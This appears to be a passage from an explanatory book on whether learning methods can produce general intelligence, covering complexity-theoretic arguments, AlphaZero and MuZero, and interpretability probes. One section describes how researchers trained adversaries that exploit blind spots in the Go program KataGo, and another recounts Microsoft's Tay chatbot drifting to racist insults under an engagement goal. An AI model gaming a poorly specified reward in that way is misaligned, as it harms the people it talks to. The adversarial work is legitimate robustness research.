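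The theorem shows only that AI-by-Learning has no fast method if NP-hard problems have none. Nobody has proved that NP-hard problems lack fast methods, but most experts believe it, which amounts to believing that P and NP are different (P ≠ NP). *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) describes how NP-hardness became a sufficient reason to regard a problem as intractable. Because the theorem's proof uses random samples, it strictly needs a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, namely that methods that make random choices can't solve NP-hard problems quickly either.

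### How the proof works

The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable in 2022. Someone gives you a source of examples, each consisting of a string of *n* bits and a label that is either 0 or 1. They also give you a size limit *k* and promise that one of these is true:

- **Perfect:** some efficient program of at most *k* bits always predicts the label correctly.
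- **Chance:** no program of at most *k* bits is right more often than ½ + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1.

We have to specify which case we mean. In the second case, the extra term is tiny. If δ is ½ and *n* is 10,000, it is 1/2¹⁰⁰, so even the best program does practically no better than a coin toss.

A perfect program's labels can be hard to tell from coin tosses, because there are about 2ᵏ programs to consider and the labels may look random until you find that program.

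Now suppose that Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning that worked whatever the distribution was. She could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each string as a situation and its label as the only "human-like" response, which makes the chance level ½. Set K equal to *k*.
2. Run the learning method on the examples to get a program.
3. Test that program on fresh examples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the most accurate program.
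5. Answer "perfect" if it clearly beats chance, and "chance" if it doesn't.

If a perfect program exists, each run has a reasonable probability of finding a program that does better than guessing. If that probability is 1 in 100, the probability that 500 runs all fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent. If no program beats chance, no number of runs will find one. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore almost always solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast method, AI-by-Learning can't have one either.

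### "Decoys"

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system made in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which may impress people but is nothing like a human mind. They predict that rigorous tests will keep exposing the difference, because a system made in a feasible amount of time must be "wrong in exponentially many situations". They apply the same conclusion to broad abilities such as language, reasoning and perception. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because anyone who could quickly make the pieces and fit them together would have a fast way to make the whole mind.

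They are partly arguing against the claim, common among AI companies, that human-level AI is inevitable. They are right that a search is certain to succeed in practice only if its method reliably finds what it is looking for in a realistic time. But people can succeed without a guarantee, as Thompson did when he evolved his circuit.

Van Rooij and Guest, two members of the group, repeated the argument for psychologists in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Current Directions in Psychological Science* in June 2026. They wrote that the sun will die before anyone creates AGI through machine learning, and warned researchers not to use AI systems in place of human participants in experiments. They had written in a preprint that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human thought and behaviour in any reliable way, but changed "possibly" to "realistically" in the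 journal. In a footnote to the preprint, they allowed that such systems may mimic people on well-defined tasks.

The remark about the sun goes well beyond the theorem, which describes how the required computing time grows as situations become more complicated. The theorem doesn't give a number of years for situations of any particular size.

### Whose behaviour is it?

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap between van Rooij and colleagues' theorem and their conclusion. They introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof D can be any distribution from which a computer can draw examples reasonably fast. The proof needs D to be this general, because a method that could learn only human behaviour might be useless on Perfect-vs-Chance. So they have shown that no fast method can learn every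 pattern that an efficient program could produce, which, as Guerzhoy points out, computer scientists already knew. This leaves open whether a fast method could learn the patterns in what people do.

Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, the image-recognition test. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that no machine could feasibly learn to label those images, but neural networks had learned to do it well by 2012. The same reasoning would even apply to judging whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which a program can do by adding up the pixel values and dividing by the number of pixels.

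Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players nearly always make legal moves, for example, and people rarely answer a question with a random string of letters. A learning method whose built-in preferences suit such patterns could do well on them and badly elsewhere, as we would expect from the no-free-lunch theorems.

To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically, then show that it includes cases as hard as the ones in Perfect-vs-Chance. Guerzhoy considers one way to attempt this. People can follow algorithms, and some algorithms, such as cryptographic hash functions, scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can learn to predict the output from examples. But people usually need pen and paper for a long calculation. Learning might become much easier if the data included their working, and the task would be artificial if it didn't. Failing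 to predict messages enciphered with a secret random key wouldn't show that a machine lacked a human-like mind, because a person couldn't learn to predict them either.

Van Rooij has given at least a partial defence. According to Guerzhoy, she and her colleagues stress that the distribution D is not completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to sample from it in a reasonable time. He replies that this still allows countless distributions that no human would produce. His reply is a good one. Van Rooij and Guest restated the theorem in 2026 without mentioning his objection.

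The low bar is also a problem because it makes the formal task easy for some kinds of human behaviour, even though the task is hard for distributions in general. Suppose the situations are questions typed to a stranger, and the behaviours are all possible strings of text. Nearly all of those strings are gibberish, so picking one at random almost never gives a human-like answer. A program that always replies "I'm not sure" does far better, because people often say that, and so it satisfies the inequality. Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless maintain that existing AI systems fail to meet their standard. They could raise the bar to exclude such a program, but then they would need the precise account of "human-like" that Guerzhoy says is missing.

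### Why hardness in general doesn't settle one case

NP-hardness describes a family of problems. Guerzhoy's example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to a list of variables makes a logical formula true. SAT is NP-hard, but if every condition in the formula involves only two variables, a fast method solves it. So knowing that something is a SAT problem doesn't tell you whether it is difficult. Similarly, no known fast method can handle every Super Mario Brothers level, but children finish the levels in the actual game.

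Human behaviour could be one of the hard cases. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown otherwise, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. But anyone who says it is a hard case has to give a reason specific to human behaviour.

### What changed in October 2026

The version of SAT in which each condition involves three variables is called 3-SAT. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which says that there is some constant c > 0 for which every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, where *n* is now the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their AI models had refuted it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main part of OpenAI's new running time as:

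2^O(n log log n ÷ √log n)

The O allows for a constant multiplier. The exponent grows more slowly than *n*, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but the difference is small. If *n* rises from a million to 10³⁰, the exponent per variable falls by less than a third. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo expected immediate consequences for almost no one outside his field.

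The result doesn't affect the AI-by-Learning theorem, which doesn't depend on ETH. The theorem depends on NP-hard problems having no fast method, and P versus NP is still open. But the refutation weakens the case that the number of steps must grow exponentially, because researchers often assumed ETH to show this and no longer can. P ≠ NP would rule out only methods whose number of steps grows like a fixed power of *n*. A method taking n^(log n) steps would still count as intractable, but when *n* is 1,000 it takes about 10³⁰ steps, while one taking 2ⁿ steps takes about 10³⁰¹.

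AI-by-Learning may still take a great deal of computation. Fortnow points out that the new algorithm gives no new result for the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. He also warns that the consequences people drew from ETH may be true even though ETH is false. So learning an arbitrary distribution may well take exponential time, but there is less reason to be sure of it.

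The refutation should also make people somewhat less confident about unproved assumptions of this kind. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove several of them in the near future, including a stronger form of ETH. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces an older note in which Gasarch gave his reasons for believing P ≠ NP. One was that many people had looked for a fast method and failed. That now counts for less, since AI models have found an algorithm that people had missed for decades. Gasarch was more impressed that a fast method for SAT would make every problem in NP easy, and the new algorithm doesn't affect this reason. Even a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't answer Guerzhoy, because it wouldn't show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

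### Would the theorem rule out evolution too?

Natural selection didn't learn from samples of human behaviour, since there were no people to copy, so AI-by-Learning doesn't describe what it did. But van Rooij and colleagues also argue more broadly that building a human-like mind by any method amounts to searching a space of possibilities. If every such search took exponentially many steps, evolution should have failed. Cotra estimates that evolution had 10⁴¹ operations available, or about 2¹³⁶. A search that took 2ⁿ steps for situations of n bits would have used them all up at 136 bits, about 17 characters of ordinary text, and people cope with far more complicated situations. Either making a human mind is not exponentially hard in this sense, or evolution was extraordinarily lucky, and the selection effect means we can't rule out luck.

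Children are a harder case for the broader argument. A child sees a limited sample of what people do and grows up to behave like a person, usually within twenty years. This is consistent with the theorem, because a child's brain has to learn only one distribution, not every possible one, and evolution gave it a head start. But it shows that some learner can acquire human behaviour from a feasible amount of experience. The theorem doesn't establish whether engineers can find another such learner.

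The theorem also doesn't favour designers who understand minds over those who don't. Ingenia may use any method she likes, so she could start with a complete theory of intelligence, and if the theorem really showed that she couldn't build a mind, she would fail even with that theory. Van Rooij and colleagues seem to accept this. They recommend slow theoretical work to explain human thinking, and reject what they call "makeism", which includes the belief that building a mind would be enough to explain it. Deutsch can't easily cite them in support of his view, because he thinks the right theory would allow people to build a mind.

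Guerzhoy's objection leaves a larger role for understanding, because designers might use a theory of intelligence to make a learning method that suits the patterns in human behaviour. But they might also find such a method by trial and error.

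## What did AlphaZero work out for itself, and what was it given?

Engineers have found a learning method that suits at least one hard kind of problem, board games in which both players can see everything. In December 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, then beat a champion program at each. A year later Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) described it in *AlphaZero* as a system that "taught itself from scratch". How far it supports the case for trial and error depends on what the program was given at the start.

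### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a position and gives each move a probability p, a rough estimate of how promising the move is before any search. It also gives a value v between −1 and +1, a forecast of whether the player to move will lose (−1) or win (+1). Training starts with random weights, so both outputs are useless at first.

The search looks ahead. During training, it runs 800 simulations before every move. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the result to update its record of every move that led there. To decide which line to follow, the program picks the move with the highest total of:

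Q + c × P × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, P is the network's probability for it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The total visits are the sum of N over all the moves available in the position. The rule comes from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues on AlphaZero's Go-only predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. In AlphaZero, c starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly.

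Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times and there are three legal moves:

| Move | P | N | Q | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 15 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.2 | 5 | −0.20 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

For B, the second term is 1.25 × 0.3 × 10 ÷ 16, or about 0.23. The search tries B next, even though A has the better average, because it has already looked at A 80 times. If B leads to a position that the network rates at −0.91, which is nearly lost, B's average falls to (15 × 0.05 − 0.91) ÷ 16 = −0.01 and its total to 0.21, so the search tries C next.

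After 800 simulations, the program chooses a move with a probability proportional to its visits. If the search visited A 200 times, B 560 times and C 40 times, these probabilities, written π, are 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. They are usually a better guide than the network's first impression, because they take the lookahead into account. So the program trains the network to predict them, and also to predict the result of the game, z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Gradient descent reduces this quantity:

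loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + k × (sum of the squared weights)

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's. The third, in which k is a small constant, keeps the weights from growing too large. In the example, if v was 0.1 and the player won, the first term is 0.9² = 0.81. The second is 1.10, and would fall to 0.75 if p matched π exactly.

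A better network improves the next search, which gives the network a better target to imitate. Turing noticed that rewards carry very little information. The search helps with this problem because it provides a target for every move, while even a long game of chess has only one result.

The process also needs the rules to supply some correct results, or the search would only be averaging the network's own guesses. Near the end of a game, the search reaches finished positions, and the rules determine who has won. The network can learn to recognise positions just before a win, then positions that lead to those, and so on back towards the opening.

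### The results of 2017 and 2018

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), a preprint, reported the first results. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) gave the full account in *Science* a year later, with longer matches. In both, the team trained a separate network for each game. They used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to play the training games and 64 newer ones (16 in the *Science* paper) to adjust the weights.

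| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training games (preprint) | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time (preprint) | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Training time (*Science*) | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| Opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero |
| Result (preprint, 100 games) | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 60 wins, 40 losses |
| Result (*Science*) | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | won 91.2% | won 61% |

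AlphaZero played about 1,400 games a second during its nine hours of chess training. A person playing ten games a day would need about 170 lifetimes of seventy years each to reach the same total.

The chess match in the *Science* paper was a better test than the earlier one in the preprint, where each program had a fixed minute for every move. In the later match, each had three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move, and Stockfish ran on as many processor cores as it had in the computer chess championship. Stockfish now uses a neural network too, and is far stronger than the version AlphaZero beat.

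AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. It won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Training had evidently made the network good at picking out the few lines worth examining, without anyone telling it which those were. It also arrived at the twelve most popular human chess openings without seeing a human game.

After three hours of teaching itself Go, AlphaGo Zero grabbed stones greedily, as human beginners do. After 19 hours, its games showed the basics of keeping groups of stones alive and surrounding territory. But it was slow to understand ladders, zigzag chases across the board which people learn early. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to imitate expert human players. That network improved faster at first and was better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it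 within a day.

### What DeepMind built in

Before AlphaZero played its first game, its designers had supplied:

- **The rules.** A perfect simulator gave the search the legal moves in any position, the position each would lead to, and whether the game was over.
- **A clear signal of success.** Every finished game counted as a win, a draw or a loss. Chess and shogi games that went on too long counted as draws.
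- **The tree search**, including the rule for choosing which line to follow.
- **The design of the network.** Its layers fitted the grid of the board, and applied the same pattern detectors everywhere on it.
- **A way to write down moves.** In chess, the program chose one of 64 squares to move a piece from and one of 73 ways to move it, which gives 4,672 combinations.
- **Tuned settings.** For example, the program added random noise to the network's probabilities so that the search would sometimes try unlikely moves, and the designers scaled this noise to the usual number of legal moves in each game.

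Silver and colleagues published a list of the "domain knowledge" in AlphaZero. It includes the rules, the grid, the move encoding, the noise and the limit on game length. It omits the tree search, presumably because they counted only knowledge about particular games, and the same search works for all three.

Some of these choices mattered much more than others. The format used for moves made little difference, since a plain list of moves gave almost the same result after slightly slower training. AlphaZero also didn't need to be told about Go's symmetry. A Go position is essentially the same if you rotate or reflect the board, and AlphaGo Zero used this to turn each training position into eight. AlphaZero did not, and still won most of its games against AlphaGo Zero.

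The design of the network made a large difference to playing strength. AlphaGo Zero used a "residual" network, a type borrowed from image recognition, in which signals can take shortcuts past some of the layers. This added more than 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of games. Using one network instead of two to produce the move probabilities and the value added about 600 more.

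### Was it a blank slate?

DeepMind described AlphaZero's learning as *tabula rasa*, Latin for "blank slate". The psychologist Gary Marcus thinks this was badly misleading. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, describes what any mind can do, natural or artificial, as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for built-in algorithms, *r* for built-in ways of representing things, *k* for built-in knowledge and *e* for experience. A true blank slate would have no *r* or *k*, and only a minimal *a*, such as a rule for adjusting weights after a reward. Marcus points out that none of these was zero in AlphaZero and its predecessors. Programmers had built in the tree search, so the programs did not learn to look ahead. Most of AlphaGo Zero's seventeen designers also knew Go well, and one had been European champion four times.

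Marcus compares these programs with an earlier DeepMind system that learned to play Atari video games. That system received only the screen pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves. It was given no rules and used no tree search. Marcus suspects that DeepMind tried it on Go, that it failed, and that nobody reported the failure. He argues that if it could not have mastered Go, then AlphaGo's success came partly from its extra structure and shows "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with".

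Marcus had no evidence that anyone had run this experiment, but DeepMind's figures support his conclusion about the search. With search, the strongest version of AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185. The same network without search, playing whichever move it rated best without looking ahead, had a rating of 3,055. By the usual Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search.

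Marcus is right that AlphaZero was not a blank slate, but DeepMind built in almost no knowledge of how to play well. The Stockfish of 2017 relied on features that experts had worked out by hand, such as the values of the pieces, the safety of the king and the structure of the pawns. It could also use a book of openings and tables of solved endgames. AlphaZero had none of this. It started with the rules and a general method of looking ahead, and had to learn the rest by playing.

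Marcus also sees evolution as a way of producing machinery with built-in knowledge, not as a way of doing without it. Engineers might still find such machinery by trial and error, as evolution did.

### Taking out the rules

Marcus thought DeepMind was unlikely to have the same success if it removed more of the human knowledge. Within two years, DeepMind had removed one of the largest pieces with MuZero, which searched without a simulator of the game (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*).

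AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the position after each imagined move, to exclude illegal moves, and to stop when the game was over. MuZero's search used a learned model for all three tasks. One part of its network turned the current position into a list of numbers. A second part took that list and an imagined move and produced a new list, which represented the situation after the move. A third part used each list to give the move probabilities and the value.

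Training adjusted these numbers only to improve the predictions of good moves, results and rewards, so they didn't have to describe a board. The network soon learned to give low probabilities to illegal moves, since they never occurred in the games it trained on. It also learned to keep predicting the same result when an imagined line of play went on past checkmate.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also outscored the previous best program, R2D2, on 42 of 57 Atari games. Its learned model of Go worked well even in searches about a hundred times longer than those used in training.

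Schrittwieser and colleagues say that MuZero did this without any knowledge of the rules. That is true of how it planned ahead, but during a real game the surrounding software supplied the legal moves in the current position, carried out the chosen moves correctly and reported the result. MuZero was like someone learning chess with an arbiter who prevents illegal moves and says who has won, but never explains anything.

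MuZero's designers also kept much of AlphaZero. They used almost the same network design, the same search constants and the same 800 simulations per move in board games. Above all, they kept the tree search. In one experiment, they trained a similar network on the video game Ms. Pac-Man using a standard method without search, and it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Marcus therefore seems to have been wrong about the rules, but MuZero still uses the tree search he emphasised.

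### What did the designers understand?

AlphaZero's designers understood the goal perfectly, because a board game defines success exactly. A computer can apply that definition millions of times without error or human judgment. Lyre (2019), in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, considers the need to specify such a target a clear limitation of the program.

DeepMind's researchers also understood the process well, since they had written every step of it. Mathematicians had proved that a search of this general kind approaches perfect play if it runs for long enough, but the proof doesn't show how well 800 simulations will work with an imperfect network. Earlier research had suggested that a program trained by self-play might keep cycling through the same strategies, or forget old skills as it learned new ones. DeepMind ran the training and found that neither problem occurred.

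Researchers had also found some of AlphaZero's main ingredients by trial and error. Plaat, who has worked on game programs since he was a student, recalls that researchers had believed since the 1950s that a search must try every move, in case a strong attack lay behind a harmless-looking one. Monte Carlo tree search, which appeared in 2006, deliberately skipped moves and worked much better in Go. Most researchers also thought neural networks were too slow and inaccurate for games, and theses by several students who tried them anyway seemed to confirm this, until later experiments changed their minds. So the structure that Marcus emphasises came partly from human trial and error, though the people doing it knew a great deal about games and computers.

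AlphaZero's designers understood very little about how it chose its moves. They could follow every multiplication that led to a move, but couldn't say what the numbers in the network stood for, or why it rated one quiet position above another.

AlphaZero's builders had no theory of intelligence, only a much narrower account of how to play a board game, which is to look ahead and judge the positions you could reach. Turing and the mathematician Claude Shannon had both described computer chess this way by the early 1950s. Someone who thinks theory must come first could reasonably call this a small theory of one kind of thinking. On that view, AlphaZero shows that a small theory and a lot of practice can produce play that nobody could have programmed directly.

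### What researchers later found inside

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examines whether a network that has never seen a human game contains anything a human player would recognise. The team included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik.

The researchers started with concepts that a computer can calculate from a position, such as whether a player has a "passed" pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop) or how freely the pieces can move. They fed the network a large set of positions and recorded the activity in its layers. Then they looked for a weighted sum of this activity that would predict each concept. They repeated this "probing" for every block of layers and at many stages of training to find where and when each concept appeared.

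The probes found many human concepts in AlphaZero's network. They could often predict a concept better from the network's inner layers than from the raw description of the board, which means that the network had computed something relevant to it. Many of the concepts appeared at about the same time early in training, when the program's choice of moves was also changing rapidly. They developed in much the same way in a second training run.

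The team also tried to predict the network's evaluation of a position from sets of human concepts. Early in training, the best predictor was material, meaning which side had more and better pieces. King safety and piece mobility became important only later. A human beginner might well learn these things in the same order, though the team found that AlphaZero's choice of openings did not simply repeat the history of human chess.

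McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that probing can show that the network contains information about king safety, but not that the network uses it to choose a move. They considered their results "far from a complete understanding" of AlphaZero, four years after the program had beaten Stockfish.

These probes could find only concepts that people already had. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ones that people lacked. Their method had four stages:

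1. They looked for patterns of activity in the network that could account for AlphaZero's plans, using both the network and the search. They preferred patterns that involved as few units as possible.
2. They compared AlphaZero's games with human games, and kept only patterns containing information that was missing from the human ones.
3. They tried to teach each concept to another AI system that didn't have it, and kept the ones that helped it to play.
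4. They turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles and gave them to four of the world's top grandmasters.

In one of the puzzle positions, most players would capture on the king's side with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to the back row, preparing to regroup on the other side of the board. This is the only plan that keeps its advantage.

The grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's choices in examples of the same concepts. All four found more of its moves afterwards. They said they understood and appreciated its plans, which often combined familiar ideas in ways that broke the usual principles. The study can't show precisely how much they learned, because it had only four players and compared each with their own earlier score. Some of the improvement may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. But the study is decent evidence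 that AlphaZero had discovered something about chess that the best human players did not know and could partly learn.

This research reverses the order that Yudkowsky's would-be aircraft builders were supposed to follow. DeepMind first built a player that nobody understood, and people could then learn about chess from it.

### A hole in superhuman Go

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that programs trained this way can be superhuman and still have a weakness that an amateur would not. They attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, which learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. KataGo's developer had added some human knowledge, including a feature that marks stones an opponent can catch in a ladder. This and other changes reduced the computation needed to train it by several orders of magnitude compared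 with earlier programs.

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the "adversary", solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. They used AlphaZero's method, except that the adversary played against KataGo instead of itself. The adversary had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could run KataGo's network to get its response to any position.

The first adversary the researchers trained won by getting a version of KataGo that played without search to pass too early. This ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules used in computer Go. With about a thousandth as much training as KataGo, it won 99.9 per cent of its games. After the researchers blocked this trick by restricting when KataGo could pass, further training produced a different and more serious attack.

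In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large group in the shape of a ring, then surrounded it. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late to save the stones. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72 per cent even when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. Training the adversary took less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

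The adversary was a weak Go player that human amateurs could beat. Strong human players learned its trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. AlphaZero probably had similar weaknesses. Wang and colleagues report that, at about the same time, another team trained an adversary that won 65 per cent of its games against an AlphaZero replica running 800 simulations a move.

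Self-play tends to remove weaknesses that are easy to find, because a program that finds one will use it against its own copy, which then learns to defend against it. This weakness remained, presumably because two strong copies rarely produce that kind of ring. The problem could not show up in KataGo's record of wins, which measured play only in positions its opponents had reached.

KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that this helped but did not stop the attacks. Researchers retrained an earlier adversary, which then won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move. The developer added positions from that attack too. Another retrained adversary, which made a larger and more oblong ring, then won 56 per cent of games against the May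 2024 version, even though KataGo examined 65,536 positions a move. These rates are lower than the original ones, so the extra training may have narrowed the range of attacks that work.

If the developer had known how the network judges whether a group of stones is safe, he might have seen why it misjudges rings and corrected the problem directly. He didn't, so he could only add examples of each attack after someone had found it and hope that the network would generalize from them.

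## Does AlphaZero's success carry over to a general mind?

Self-play left KataGo with a weakness that an amateur could exploit, but it still made programs far better at chess and Go than the people who built them. Some people see this as a model for building a mind. Their argument is an analogy:

1. AlphaZero's makers gave it the rules and a way to learn, and it came to play chess better than they knew how to.
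2. General intelligence is a skill, as chess is.
3. So a program can acquire general intelligence in the same way.

The first premise is true if "a way to learn" includes the tree search. The second could be true without supporting the conclusion, because people can't learn every skill in the same way. Someone can learn to juggle through repeated failure, but can't learn bomb disposal that way because the first mistake could be fatal. So the argument also needs the premise that the conditions that let AlphaZero learn chess by trial and error hold for everything else a mind has to learn. In chess, AlphaZero had a perfect simulator, an unambiguous result, an opponent about as strong as itself, easy repetition and a fixed goal.

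### What the wider world supplies

In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), Chelsea Finn, who used AI to control robot arms, pointed out that the famous game-playing results all came from settings that a computer could simulate perfectly. A robot arm can learn the basic physics of movement in simulation, but simulators miss much of what happens when surfaces touch, so the robot also needs real practice at a task like screwing on a bottle cap.

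MuZero partly answers this, since it planned with a learned model, but it still trained in software that applied the rules perfectly. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Quanta Magazine that there is a huge difference between a perfect model and a learned estimate, especially when reality is complex.

Practice in the physical world is also slow. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours. If a robot took a minute over each attempt at the bottle cap, 44 million attempts would take about 84 years. A thousand robots could finish them in a month, but nobody could run 44 million trials of a new drug.

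Success is often harder to define than it is in chess. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos gave the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to engage people. By his account, racist insults turned out to engage people best, and Microsoft withdrew Tay in less than a day. A self-driving car has to deliver its passenger promptly, obey the law and give proper weight to human life when it is unsure what lies ahead. Nobody has a formula that balances these goals correctly in every case.

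Self-play also keeps the difficulty right, because the opponent improves along with the program. A beginner who played only grandmasters would lose every game, so she couldn't tell from the results which of her moves had been good. Tasks like treating diseases and designing bridges don't get easier to suit a learner, and human students usually rely on teachers to find them problems they can almost solve.

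Programs soon overcame some apparent limits, though. When the article came out, they still couldn't beat the best players of StarCraft II, a war game in which each side sees only part of the map. Kahn says DeepMind's AlphaStar, from 2019, could beat them. Unlike AlphaZero, which started from scratch, AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players from recordings of their games.

DeepMind also hoped that AlphaZero's techniques would help predict how proteins fold. This looked promising because the problem resembled a game. Chemists roughly knew the rules, there were far too many possible shapes to check one by one, and an online game, Foldit, even scored players on the shapes they folded. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the prediction problem in 2020, but instead of using self-play, it learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out by experiment.

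### A program that can't refuse to play

Deutsch complains that engineers improve chess programs by narrowing what the programs consider, and this is also an objection to the analogy. The programs' goal has not changed since Turing designed one in 1948. A person can also learn to win at chess, as Deutsch points out, but she can refuse to play, choose an interesting move over a winning one, or invent a new game. He says that programmers make chess programs incapable of such ideas, and that this restriction is how the programs play.

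AlphaZero fits part of this description, since it beat Stockfish while examining a thousandth as many positions. But human experts ignore most legal moves too, and a grandmaster who concentrates during a game can still give up chess the next day. Training also widened AlphaZero's range in one respect, by leading it to plans that strong human players would normally have dismissed.

The important difference between AlphaZero and a person is that AlphaZero can only evaluate positions and choose moves, not that its attention is narrow. It cannot propose a new game. More chess would not give it that ability or turn it into a mind, and hardly anyone thinks it would. People who defend the analogy want to use the same method in a much richer environment.

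### One simple goal in a complicated world

In *Reward is Enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argue that a simple goal can require many abilities if the environment is complicated enough. To avoid hunger, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the location. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness might need to follow conversations to predict future messes, and to persuade children to make less mess.

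Silver and his co-authors point to Go, where researchers had worked separately on openings, tactics and endgames and had trouble combining the results. AlphaZero learned all of these together because winning required them. Silver and his co-authors also suspect that the choice of reward may not matter much, since many different goals in the same rich world would require similar abilities. If so, designers wouldn't need to find one particular reward to produce a mind.

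This is a good answer to the idea that a fixed reward must produce a narrow program. But part of the hypothesis is nearly true by definition. If keeping a kitchen perfectly clean requires understanding language, then a robot that does it must understand language, however its makers built it. That doesn't explain how to build the robot, and the four researchers acknowledge that a good enough learner might need algorithms nobody has discovered.

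"Reward is Enough" also conjectures that learning by trial and error in a rich environment would produce general intelligence, and the analogy with AlphaZero depends on this. Squirrels are poor evidence for the conjecture. They have been avoiding hunger in complicated forests for tens of millions of years without acquiring language. Greater intelligence might have helped them find more nuts, but they found enough to survive without it.

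The robot would also need credit for partial progress. The four researchers say that learning from a long stream of experience is impossible without such intermediate feedback. The robot's first attempts at conversation would probably leave the kitchen as dirty as before, so the cleanliness score wouldn't show which attempts had come closest to making sense.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, argue for scoring a system's goals separately rather than combining them into one number. Suppose a cleaning robot earns ten points for a clean floor and loses one for frightening a child. If it does both, it scores nine, the same as if it had cleaned slightly less well and frightened nobody. Keeping the scores separate is a sensible precaution, but the objection doesn't count against trial and error itself, because a training process can use several scores.

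### Sutton's lesson from history

Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* describes a pattern in the history of AI. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helped for a while but then held them back, and others overtook them with methods that used more computing power for search and learning. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, some teams programmed in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical methods that used less of this knowledge and did much more calculation.

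Sutton thinks researchers keep making this mistake because computing power hardly changes during a typical project, so adding knowledge looks like the only way to improve. Over longer periods, computation gets much cheaper. If its price halves every two years, the same money buys about a thousand times as much after twenty years. Methods that learn or search can use all of that extra computation, but it doesn't improve an expert's hand-written rules.

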